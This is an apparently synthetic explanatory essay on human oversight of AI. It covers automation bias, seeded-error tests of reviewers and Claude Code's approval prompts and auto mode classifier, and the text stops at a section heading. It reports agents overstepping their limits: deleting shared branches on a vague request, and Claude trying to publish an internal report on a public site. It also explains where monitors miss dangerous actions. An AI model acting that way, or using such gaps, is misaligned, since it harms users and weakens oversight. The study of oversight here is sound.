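# Human control of AI at scale, and when visible oversight is only theatre

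## Three claims about human control of AI

Human control of artificial intelligence is the ability of people to direct, check and stop AI systems that make or shape decisions. Its most familiar form is human oversight, in which someone with the preparation and power to intervene monitors a system to reduce harm. Many laws and official guidelines now call for oversight when courts, welfare agencies or police forces use algorithms, and vendors point to it when critics question their products. People disagree about how much control a human presence provides, how people can control systems that decide faster than a person can read, and whether the benefits of control outweigh its drawbacks.

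Suppose a bank's software reads a loan application, computes a risk score and recommends refusal. A clerk opens the file, sees the score and signs the letter, so the applicant receives a decision with a person's name on it. The clerk now gets four hundred files a day, up from ten before the bank bought the software.

The scale claim is that human agency over AI must grow with the number and speed of AI decisions. The clerk still signs every letter, but the working day has not grown, so each applicant gets a fortieth of the attention they used to get. Scalable human agency would mean human influence over outcomes that does not shrink as AI decisions become faster and more numerous.

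According to the theatre claim, human oversight is only for show when the visible human has no built-in role in making decisions. If the clerk who signs the letter cannot check what the score is based on, or has no authority to overrule it, the signature changes only how the letter looks.

The continuity claim, a reply to both, is that progress depends on continuity and not on a human face. It covers two quite different arguments. The operational argument is that work should run without stopping for human approval, because the stops do more harm than they prevent. On this view, applicants wait longer and the bank pays a salary, while the clerk catches almost nothing. The succession argument is the much larger claim that what matters is that civilisation or intelligence continues, whether or not humans direct it. A person can accept one argument and reject the other. Counting the clerk's catches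 and delays could refute the operational argument at this bank, but such counts have no bearing on the succession argument, which is about what has value.

Much of the scholarly writing supports a premise of one of these claims without drawing the conclusion. For example, *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of capacities, including having goals, forming expectations, planning and learning, and describes autonomy as the capacity to do all this without outside control. A driverless taxi needs a good deal of autonomy because the rider cannot specify every action in advance and the car must avoid accidents too quickly to consult a human controller. Chai and Railton write that this autonomy reduces human control, which is the worry behind the scale claim. But they also describe AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself,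 whose developers found that it improved as they removed human input. This gives the continuity side only limited support, because lending, unlike chess, has no fixed rule for success, so somebody must go on deciding what a good loan decision is.

### In the loop, on the loop

The clerk is a human in the loop, because the refusal takes effect only after a person acts. If the bank lets the letters go out automatically while a supervisor watches a screen and can halt the run, the supervisor is a human on the loop. When the person does nothing, the work stops in the first arrangement but continues in the second. This difference is smaller than it looks, because a clerk with four hundred files and a queue behind them has every reason to sign by habit, and an unexamined refusal then goes out just as it would have on the loop.

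Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations with too little scrutiny, affects both arrangements. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) distinguishes omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence. A clerk makes a commission error by signing a refusal when payslips in the file show that the software has the income wrong. Green cites London police officers who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

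Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably, so laziness is a poor explanation of this bias. If nothing bad happens for a while, turning away becomes a habit, which psychologists have called "learned carelessness". Improving a system can therefore make reviewers less likely to catch its rare failures. Training helps somewhat, but in the studies that Green reviews it never removes the bias.

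### Two accounts of real control

Philosophers and human-factors researchers have given two answers to what counts as human control if a signature does not. One is about whole systems and the other is about the overseer, and other researchers now build on both.

In *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) started from the debate about autonomous weapons and set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently too. Their example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was relying on the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow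 as a wolf. A credit model fails in the same way if it refuses people because of their postcode when the bank means to refuse people who cannot repay, even if its average results are good.

Under the tracing condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand both what the system can do and that others may hold them to account for it. If the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, then nobody is in control, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

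Neither condition requires a person at the moment of decision. On this account, the bank could dismiss the clerk and keep real control, provided that the model tracked the bank's proper reasons for lending and someone accountable understood it. This supports part of the operational continuity argument, but a bank that has only the signature to show has not shown that it meets the conditions. Control also does not guarantee good conduct, since a system can faithfully serve the bad reasons of the people who run it.

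Sterz and colleagues focus more narrowly on what makes an individual overseer effective at reducing risk. They name four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. It excludes mere observers and what the paper calls pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an office where nobody takes the overseer's objections into account. Epistemic access is enough knowledge to see that a risk is near and which action would avert it. The knowledge need not be perfect. Self-control is the ability to settle on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion and tedium both prevent this. A normal person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles through an uneventful shift cannot help drifting off. An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. A racist in charge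 of a university's admissions software fails this condition. So, less obviously, does a personnel manager who must both correct unfairness in a hiring tool and invite only the candidates who look strongest.

According to the paper, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All of these come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The conditions can also conflict. Having to answer for their decisions may make overseers more attentive, but an overseer who must file a report after every override, and doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may leave a bad output alone.

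Time is the item on this list that relates to the claim about scale. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. The organisers told them that university rules required a human to check the marks, then gave them 20 minutes to check 82 answers, a little under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to spend the time unevenly, for instance on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer where they thought the AI was weak. These are the impressions of a few small groups, and the study did not measure how many marking errors they caught. Still, the workshops suggest that giving every item equal attention is the wrong way to stay in control as volume rises.

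Together, the two accounts describe integration, the opposite of theatre. Integration means that the human has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and that the system responds to what the human decides.

### Green's case against requiring a human

Governments have mostly required human oversight first and considered these conditions later, if at all. Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two contested kinds of risk assessment in the United States. They take one of three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some ask for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all three approaches fail in two ways.

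These oversight policies fail because they require things people cannot do. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal human reviewer, although European and British guidance does not count rubber-stamping as human involvement. Officials already have discretion in most high-stakes settings, and they tend to use it badly. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Meaningful oversight usually relies on explanations of the algorithm's output, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more. The underlying problem is an old irony of automation, in which an agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff and then asks the same staff to find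 its mistakes.

They also fail because the requirement makes flawed systems seem legitimate. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, as long as they kept discretion over sentences. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that he would have received the same one without the score. But judges have no reason to consult a score that may never alter a sentence, and if it does alter sentences, the court's worries about its errors and biases remain. Green advises policymakers to improve or stop using any algorithm that nobody would trust unless people overrode it often.

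The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a universal statement. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also cites experiments in which people did better when they had to commit to a judgment before seeing the algorithm's. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence overall as mixed. Still, the argument seems sound about the burden of proof, because the presence of a reviewer is not evidence that errors get caught.

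The complaint about respectability also holds when reviewers do their job well. Excellent quality control over police facial recognition would not answer the objection to mass surveillance, and would make that objection harder to press. Green therefore wants to move human control to an earlier stage. An agency would have to justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any proposed human check works. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could use the software.

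### Blame without control

The clerk does reliably serve as someone to blame when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

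Elish's fullest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* reported "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that the story omitted the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had put up with the faulty pipes for weeks. In the vocabulary of Sterz and colleagues, the operators had causal power but no epistemic access. They could change the outcome without being able to see it, which may be the most dangerous combination.

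Green describes the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the human operators. The police chief, who had put the system's error rate at 96 percent, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

If moral responsibility requires power, knowledge and self-control, then a clerk who has none of them is not responsible for the refusals, even if the clerk's name is on the letter. People in that position seem to sense this. In an experiment with overseers of a drone that crashed, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. Putting a clerk's name on the letter may therefore not even make the clerk more careful, because the person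 the public blames does not feel in charge.

### A test for theatre

Oversight theatre is a human step that makes a system look supervised but has almost no effect on the system's outcomes. It can be identified by removing the step, in a trial or a thought experiment, and checking whether the outcomes change. Two publications from 2026 also judge oversight by its effect on outcomes. One of them, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), proposes a definition from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science research. It defines oversight as a "deliberate human activity" intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. Oversight requires people who monitor and intervene, and it is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, having a person sign off on refusals is effective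 only if fewer bad refusals reach applicants.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) coined the term "fictional human oversight" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* for an arrangement that looks supervised while the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. This is close to theatre but not identical to it. A capable reviewer of a nearly flawless system changes almost nothing on an ordinary day, but may be the only thing that limits the damage when the system fails. The removal test therefore has to cover days when the system fails as well as ordinary days.

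Organisations often judge oversight by the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reverse. This rate cannot show whether reviewers have real control. For example, three banks might each send 1,000 refusals recommended by software to a reviewer.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals by the software | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong refusals the reviewer reverses | 8 | 8 | 8 |
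| Sound refusals the reviewer reverses | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Override rate | 0.8% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 2 | 72 | 44 |
| Expected catches among 50 planted errors | 40 | 5 | 40 |

Banks A and B report the same override rate. Bank A has good software and an alert reviewer, without whom its wrong decisions would rise from 2 to 10. Bank B has poor software and a reviewer who barely looks at the decisions. Without that reviewer, wrong decisions would rise from 72 to 80, a change the applicants as a group would hardly notice. Bank C has the highest override rate, which would be a sign of meaningful review under some of the guidance in Green's survey. But its reviewer leaves 44 wrong decisions where the software alone would have made 10. Removing the reviewer would prevent 34 wrong decisions, so the oversight is harmful rather than theatre.

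A low override rate can mislead because it may mean either that the software is rarely wrong or that the reviewer rarely catches its errors. Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of sound decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, so the rate alone is not enough to work out *e*, *c* and *f*. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly point out that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be ceremonial.

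A seeded-error test distinguishes the two. The bank slips files it knows to be wrong into the reviewer's queue and counts how many the reviewer reverses, which estimates *c* directly. Kasneci and Kasneci list this detection rate among their indicators of fictional oversight, along with review time per case and the rates of override and escalation. The result also helps the bank interpret its override rate. Once Bank B knows that its reviewer catches one error in ten, it can infer about eighty wrong refusals from its eight reversals. Planting files known to be sound estimates *f* in the same way, and would reveal the problem at Bank C. The same test can be used in other work, for example by planting dangerous commands among the coding agent actions that programmers are asked to approve.

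The test has weaknesses. Planted errors must resemble real ones, including kinds nobody has seen yet, and reviewers who know a test is under way will look harder than usual. A reviewer may also catch an error without changing the outcome. If the clerk flags a planted file and the refusal would have gone out anyway, the bank has found a pseudo-option. It can discover this only by following each planted file through to the refusal letter, which it must then stop from being sent.

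A test on single files misses the influence people have through systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues use this term for watching aggregate results, often over days or weeks, and retraining or redesigning the system. They distinguish it from real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. A credit officer who sees in the quarterly figures that the model refuses far too many self-employed applicants, and has it rebuilt, changes thousands of later decisions with one act. This kind of influence need not shrink as the number of decisions grows, so the scale claim is most likely to come true here. But it arrives late, and during that quarter only the clerk could have helped the applicants the bank refused.

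## Approval prompts for coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work, such as editing files, fetching web pages and running commands in the shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. A single shell command can delete a year's work or publish a password, so the AI company Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask first. The agent shows the user the command it wants to run and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. This makes the user a human in the loop, who may face hundreds of these decisions in a day.

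Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the usual term, approval fatigue, for what happens when people click through so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of prompts at that time, and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. These rates prove little by themselves, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Users' settings are better evidence, and they show that many people had turned off much of the review that the default settings required. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. About 62% had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter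 of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

Auto mode, which became the default for individual and team subscribers that August, uses a second AI model, called a classifier, to allow or block actions in place of the user. Actions that only read or search skip this check. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, because programmers can undo them. For all other actions, the classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons more slowly about whatever it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decision. When it blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

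Much of the classifier's work is deciding what the user has authorised. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode should block such a command, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

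### The planted command

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a study environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. The testers refused 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

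The testers also got worse during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but fatigue within a session explains only the smaller part of the failure, because the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start. Some may have brought a habit of clicking from their ordinary work, and others may not have recognised the danger. Rest breaks that restored every tester's initial alertness would therefore raise the refusal rate only to about 17%.

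Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier can stop a command, together they stop 943 (89.6%), which is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier stops alone. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 16. They refused only 6 (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught. Session length cannot explain this difference, because it did not affect the classifier. Perhaps some commands are hard for anyone to recognise as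 dangerous from their text, or perhaps the 116 included borderline cases.

These numbers are evidence against the common argument that a human should work beside an automatic check because the two make different mistakes. But the testers added so little mainly because they caught one error in seven, while the check already caught nearly nine in ten. They could not have added much however different their mistakes were, since even 16 extra catches would have brought the total only to 90.5%.

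It also matters whether users can overrule the classifier. If testers could, a command would stay blocked only when both the tester and the classifier objected, and the number caught would fall from 937 to 137. Real users would surely look harder at a command that a classifier had just blocked, so 137 is too low a forecast. But the risk exists in auto mode, because the agent may respond to a block by asking the user for permission. Anthropic doesn't allow this override for one category of commands, those that send code or secrets to an outside destination. Users must leave auto mode or run these commands themselves.

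By the removal test for theatre, the effect of approval prompts depends on whether the agent has another check. When it has none, removing the prompts lets roughly one more dangerous command in seven through. When it already has the classifier, removing them changes the outcome in only 6 of 1,053 cases.

### How far the study reaches

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was announcing a change it wanted users to accept. It says that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). No independent researchers have published a replication of the experiment with the testers. The testers were working outside their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer whose own database was at stake might have read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

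The planted commands may have favoured the classifier, because a command that looks clearly dangerous to a study's designers is likely to resemble the commands a classifier was designed to catch. In tests reported in Anthropic's earlier engineering post, auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, or about nine. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not asked it to overwrite the project's shared history. A human reviewer should have an advantage in such cases, because the person who gave the instruction knows best what it meant, but an obviously dangerous command planted in an unfamiliar project hardly tests that advantage.

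The 52 cases don't show how well people catch dangerous actions. Some were listed because an employee refused the action, and others because someone flagged it afterwards. There is no count of the dangerous actions that employees approved without anyone noticing.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers in its study refused harmless commands. In the earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. After a wrong block, the agent usually needs only one retry, so it can still work for hours.

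Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. An action counted as seriously harmful if it did damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval on because their work was riskier. The comparison could also mislead if the flagging works differently in the two modes.

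There is good evidence that the classifier works better than approving prompts out of habit, but not that it works better than reading them carefully, and Anthropic does not claim that it does. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. The study covers only Claude Code, so it is still unclear how the classifier compares with human approval for other kinds of work.

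### Refusing plans and refusing commands

Claude Code can also draw up a plan and ask the user to approve it before work starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap may mean that people judge whole plans better than single commands. A plan is written in ordinary language, arrives once and concerns things the user cares about, while a command is often cryptic and one of dozens.

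Several findings show that people do take an active part in planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that users make about 70% of decisions about what to do and 20% of decisions about how to do it. Each user message set off about ten actions by the agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers broke large tasks into small ones, argued with the agent over the design and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show what they wanted. These interventions changed the software the agent then produced, so the developers had real influence at this stage.

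Users' higher override rate for plans does not show that they caught more errors. A user may reject a plan because it is dangerous, because it misunderstands the task, or because they would rather have one file than two. Most plans involve such matters of taste, but single commands rarely do. If 40 plans in every 100 deserve changes and only 3 commands in every 100 do, reviewers who were equally alert to both would produce roughly the observed rates. The 39% figure is an override rate, so it has the same ambiguity as the bank's. A seeded-error test on plans could resolve this, but Anthropic's post reports none.

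Approving a plan also gives less control than it appears to, because the agent may not follow the plan. The developers in the interviews often treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, which Dhanorkar and colleagues list among the shortcuts people use to cope with too much code. Some of the worst actions never appear in a plan. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A reviewer of the plan would have seen an upload to an internal drive and had no reason to object. Auto mode blocked the attempt because it checked the command.

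Plans are therefore a good place for people to say what they want, and what they say there influences every action that follows. But people reviewing a plan can't check actions the agent improvises later, so something still has to review the commands.

### From approving to watching

Experienced users tend to move away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published when manual approval was still the default, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 5% for new users.

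Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in (being "on the loop"). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* took a less favourable view of the same data, concluding that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. The intervention rate nearly doubled, but even experienced users intervened in only about 9 of every 100 turns.

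Part of the rise in interruptions may come from turning off approval prompts. A user who approves every command can stop the agent at any prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt it. Without prompts, interrupting is the only way to stop it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder work, which needs more correction. The reasons for interrupting are mostly mundane. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. These users are clearly paying some attention, but the number of interruptions does not measure how many dangerous actions users stop.

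The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched the agent in real time, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer said that redirecting an agent mid-task did not work, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start over. The developers did most of their checking afterwards, when they read the finished code, and they checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line for serious work, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The sample is too small to represent millions of users, but the interviews describe habits that a count of interruptions leaves out.

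Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex. In data from outside developers who build on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Under the scale claim, involvement should rise with complexity. The agent makes up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. A well-timed question takes little human attention, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments. The safeguard works only when the agent detects that it is uncertain, and an agent that deletes the wrong branches usually has no doubt about the instruction.

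Anthropic concluded from these findings that regulators should not require a human to approve every action, and should look at whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The later experiment with the testers strengthened the case against requiring approval, because approval by itself caught so little. The advice about monitoring has not been tested in the same way, since nobody has planted a dangerous action and counted how many experienced users who watch their agents stop it.

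### The price of attention

By autumn 2026, human attention had become the scarce resource, at least at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that in August, the agents employees direct interactively worked six hours for each hour an employee worked. Reading all their agents' output would take even non-technical staff half their working week. Employees responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to see what the agents are doing. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, this work grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee spent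 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

An idle agent is a loss only if the work it would have done is worth more than what the human contributes by answering. A supporter of the operational continuity argument could take that 80% as a measure of the loss from human control, but Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Hochstein approaches the figures from cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that began in the early 1980s. Its central idea is that automation changes the kind of work people do rather than just reducing the amount.

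People can quickly run out of time to read every action that agents take. In a hypothetical example, a company runs 50 agents, each takes 20 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to read one action properly. Reading the 1,000 actions the agents take each hour would require 8.3 hours, so the company would need 8.3 full-time readers who did nothing else. A single reader would have 3.6 seconds per action.

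The company could instead have software pick out the riskiest tenth. One person can read those 100 actions in 50 minutes, at 30 seconds each. Let *s* be the share of dangerous actions that a person catches when skimming, and *w* the share they catch when reading well. Let *r* be the share of all dangerous actions that the software puts into the risky tenth. Skimming everything catches *s* and reading the tenth well catches *rw*, so the second method catches more whenever *rw* is greater than *s*.

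This comparison assumes that skimming catches 5% of dangerous actions, the testers' rate late in a session, that careful reading catches an optimistic 60%, and that the risky tenth of prompts contains 80% of the dangerous actions. Carefully reading only that tenth would then catch 48% of all dangerous actions. With ten dangerous actions an hour, the skimmer would stop one every two hours and the selective reader almost five every hour. Even if careful reading caught only 17%, the testers' rate at their freshest, the selective reader would still catch nearly 14% overall. This advantage depends on sorting the prompts by risk. If the tenth were chosen at random, careful reading at the 17% rate would catch less than 2% overall, and the company would do better to skim.

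Selective reading is limited because readers can't catch dangerous actions the software doesn't show them. In the example, two of the ten dangerous actions each hour never reach a person. The reader has ten minutes left each hour, enough to check 20 actions drawn at random from the 900 that would otherwise go unread. At the assumed rates, this would find one missed dangerous action in about 37 hours of work, or roughly one a week. These checks would do little to reduce harm directly, but over some months the company would learn how much its software misses and which kinds of danger it misses most.

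People overseeing real agents may have even less to read. In Anthropic's February data from outside developers, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the 50 agents would take eight irreversible actions an hour, which a person could read in four minutes. The 0.8% is a model's estimate, often made without information about what happened outside the exchange being assessed. A reversible mistake can also do damage until someone notices it. Still, asking for approval at every step looks like a poor use of attention if most steps can be undone.

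Anthropic runs its own operations on this principle at a much larger scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at once in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor screened every action before it ran. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system checked the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reached a human. People could not have screened every action themselves, because a billion decisions at 30 seconds each would take more than eight million hours.

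Fifty cases a week leave people enough time to think about each. Three layers of software select those cases, and the counts don't show whether they select the right ones. To find out, Anthropic would have to plant dangerous behaviour among the billion decisions and measure how often it reached a person, since planting it among the final fifty would test only the last reviewers.

People also influence decisions by writing the rules that the software applies. Auto mode comes with more than twenty categories of action to block, and users and administrators can add their own or change which systems it trusts. A programmer who writes such a rule affects every later decision, as the credit officer does by having a lending model rebuilt, provided that the classifier applies the rule as intended.

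### Whether the design is at fault

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of agents causes much of the weakness of human reviewers. The user of a coding agent must get a job done and supervise the agent at the same time. Plans, reasoning, commands and results arrive faster than anyone can follow, and the user must then answer a prompt when the right decision may depend on all of them. Companies measure agents by speed and finished tasks, and leave users to work out how to review them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because it tires people during a session and, over time, erodes the skills they would need to step in.

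Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers train models on human feedback and often count a user's approval as a sign of success. A tired user is more likely to approve a plan that is fluent, confident and easy to skim. Training on such approvals would reward the agent for plans of that kind, even if nobody intended it. The next tired user would then find the agent's plans even easier to approve without scrutiny. They cite evidence for parts of this loop, such as the finding that people trust flattering models more, but they present the whole loop as a possibility and have not observed it in a coding agent. To detect it, they suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

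Their remedies fall into six groups. Strategic friction makes people think at important moments, for example by having them write down their own view before they see the agent's, or state which assumption an approval rests on. Decision design reduces the number of requests by setting clear limits on what the agent may do alone and by grouping related changes into a single review. Behavioural monitoring looks for signs that people have stopped reviewing carefully, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. It also uses planted errors, or "canaries", and a reviewer who misses one might need a break or retraining. Training maintains people's expertise and teaches them to notice when their attention is slipping. Scheduling adds breaks, rotation and shared shifts. Role design gives the job to someone who is competent, has no stake in approving, and does not have to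 meet an output target at the same time.

The experiment with the testers gives some idea of what each could achieve. Breaks and rotation can undo the fall from 17% to 5% but can't raise the low starting point. Friction is meant to raise it, but it adds time to every item, so it is practical only if decision design has already cut the number of prompts. Mitchell and colleagues say that no single mechanism is sufficient, and these figures support that. Two of their proposals, limits on what the agent may do alone and automated checks before human review, closely resemble auto mode. They disagree with Anthropic more about how to help the remaining human reviewer than about using software to sort actions.

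Role design is the hardest of the six to fit to a coding agent. The person who approves a command is nearly always the person who wants the task finished, so a conflict of interest is normal. A company could have a colleague approve the riskiest actions, as many software teams already do with code changes. This would take the colleague's time and could leave the agent waiting, but it may well be justified for a deletion on a live database.

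Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. In the usage data, people do seem to adapt, though partly by switching the prompts off. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no interface can by itself remove the exhaustion of a long session. A further objection is that well-aligned models will soon make oversight unnecessary. They answer that no one has yet demonstrated such models, and that training on the approvals of worn-out reviewers would be a poor way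 to get them.

They concede that the remedies have drawbacks. People may dislike systems that make them think harder. Measuring how carefully employees review is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results against them. Employees who know how they are measured may also learn to score well without reviewing carefully, for example by leaving a prompt open for ten seconds before approving it.

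The paper reviews other people's research and does not test its remedies on coding agents. An experiment like Anthropic's could test them with few changes. One group of testers would see the usual stream of prompts. Another would see fewer prompts, grouped into batches, and would have to say what each risky command was for before approving it. If the second group still refused only about 17% of the planted commands, the case for redesigning the prompt would be weak, and companies would have more reason to direct human attention elsewhere.

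## Sign-offs that take seconds: insurance denials and military targets

The user of a coding agent mostly risks their own work, whereas insurance doctors and military officers sign decisions that affect other people. These doctors and officers have training that should help them judge those decisions well, but it is of little use if they spend only seconds on each case or if nobody expects them to look at the evidence.

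### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

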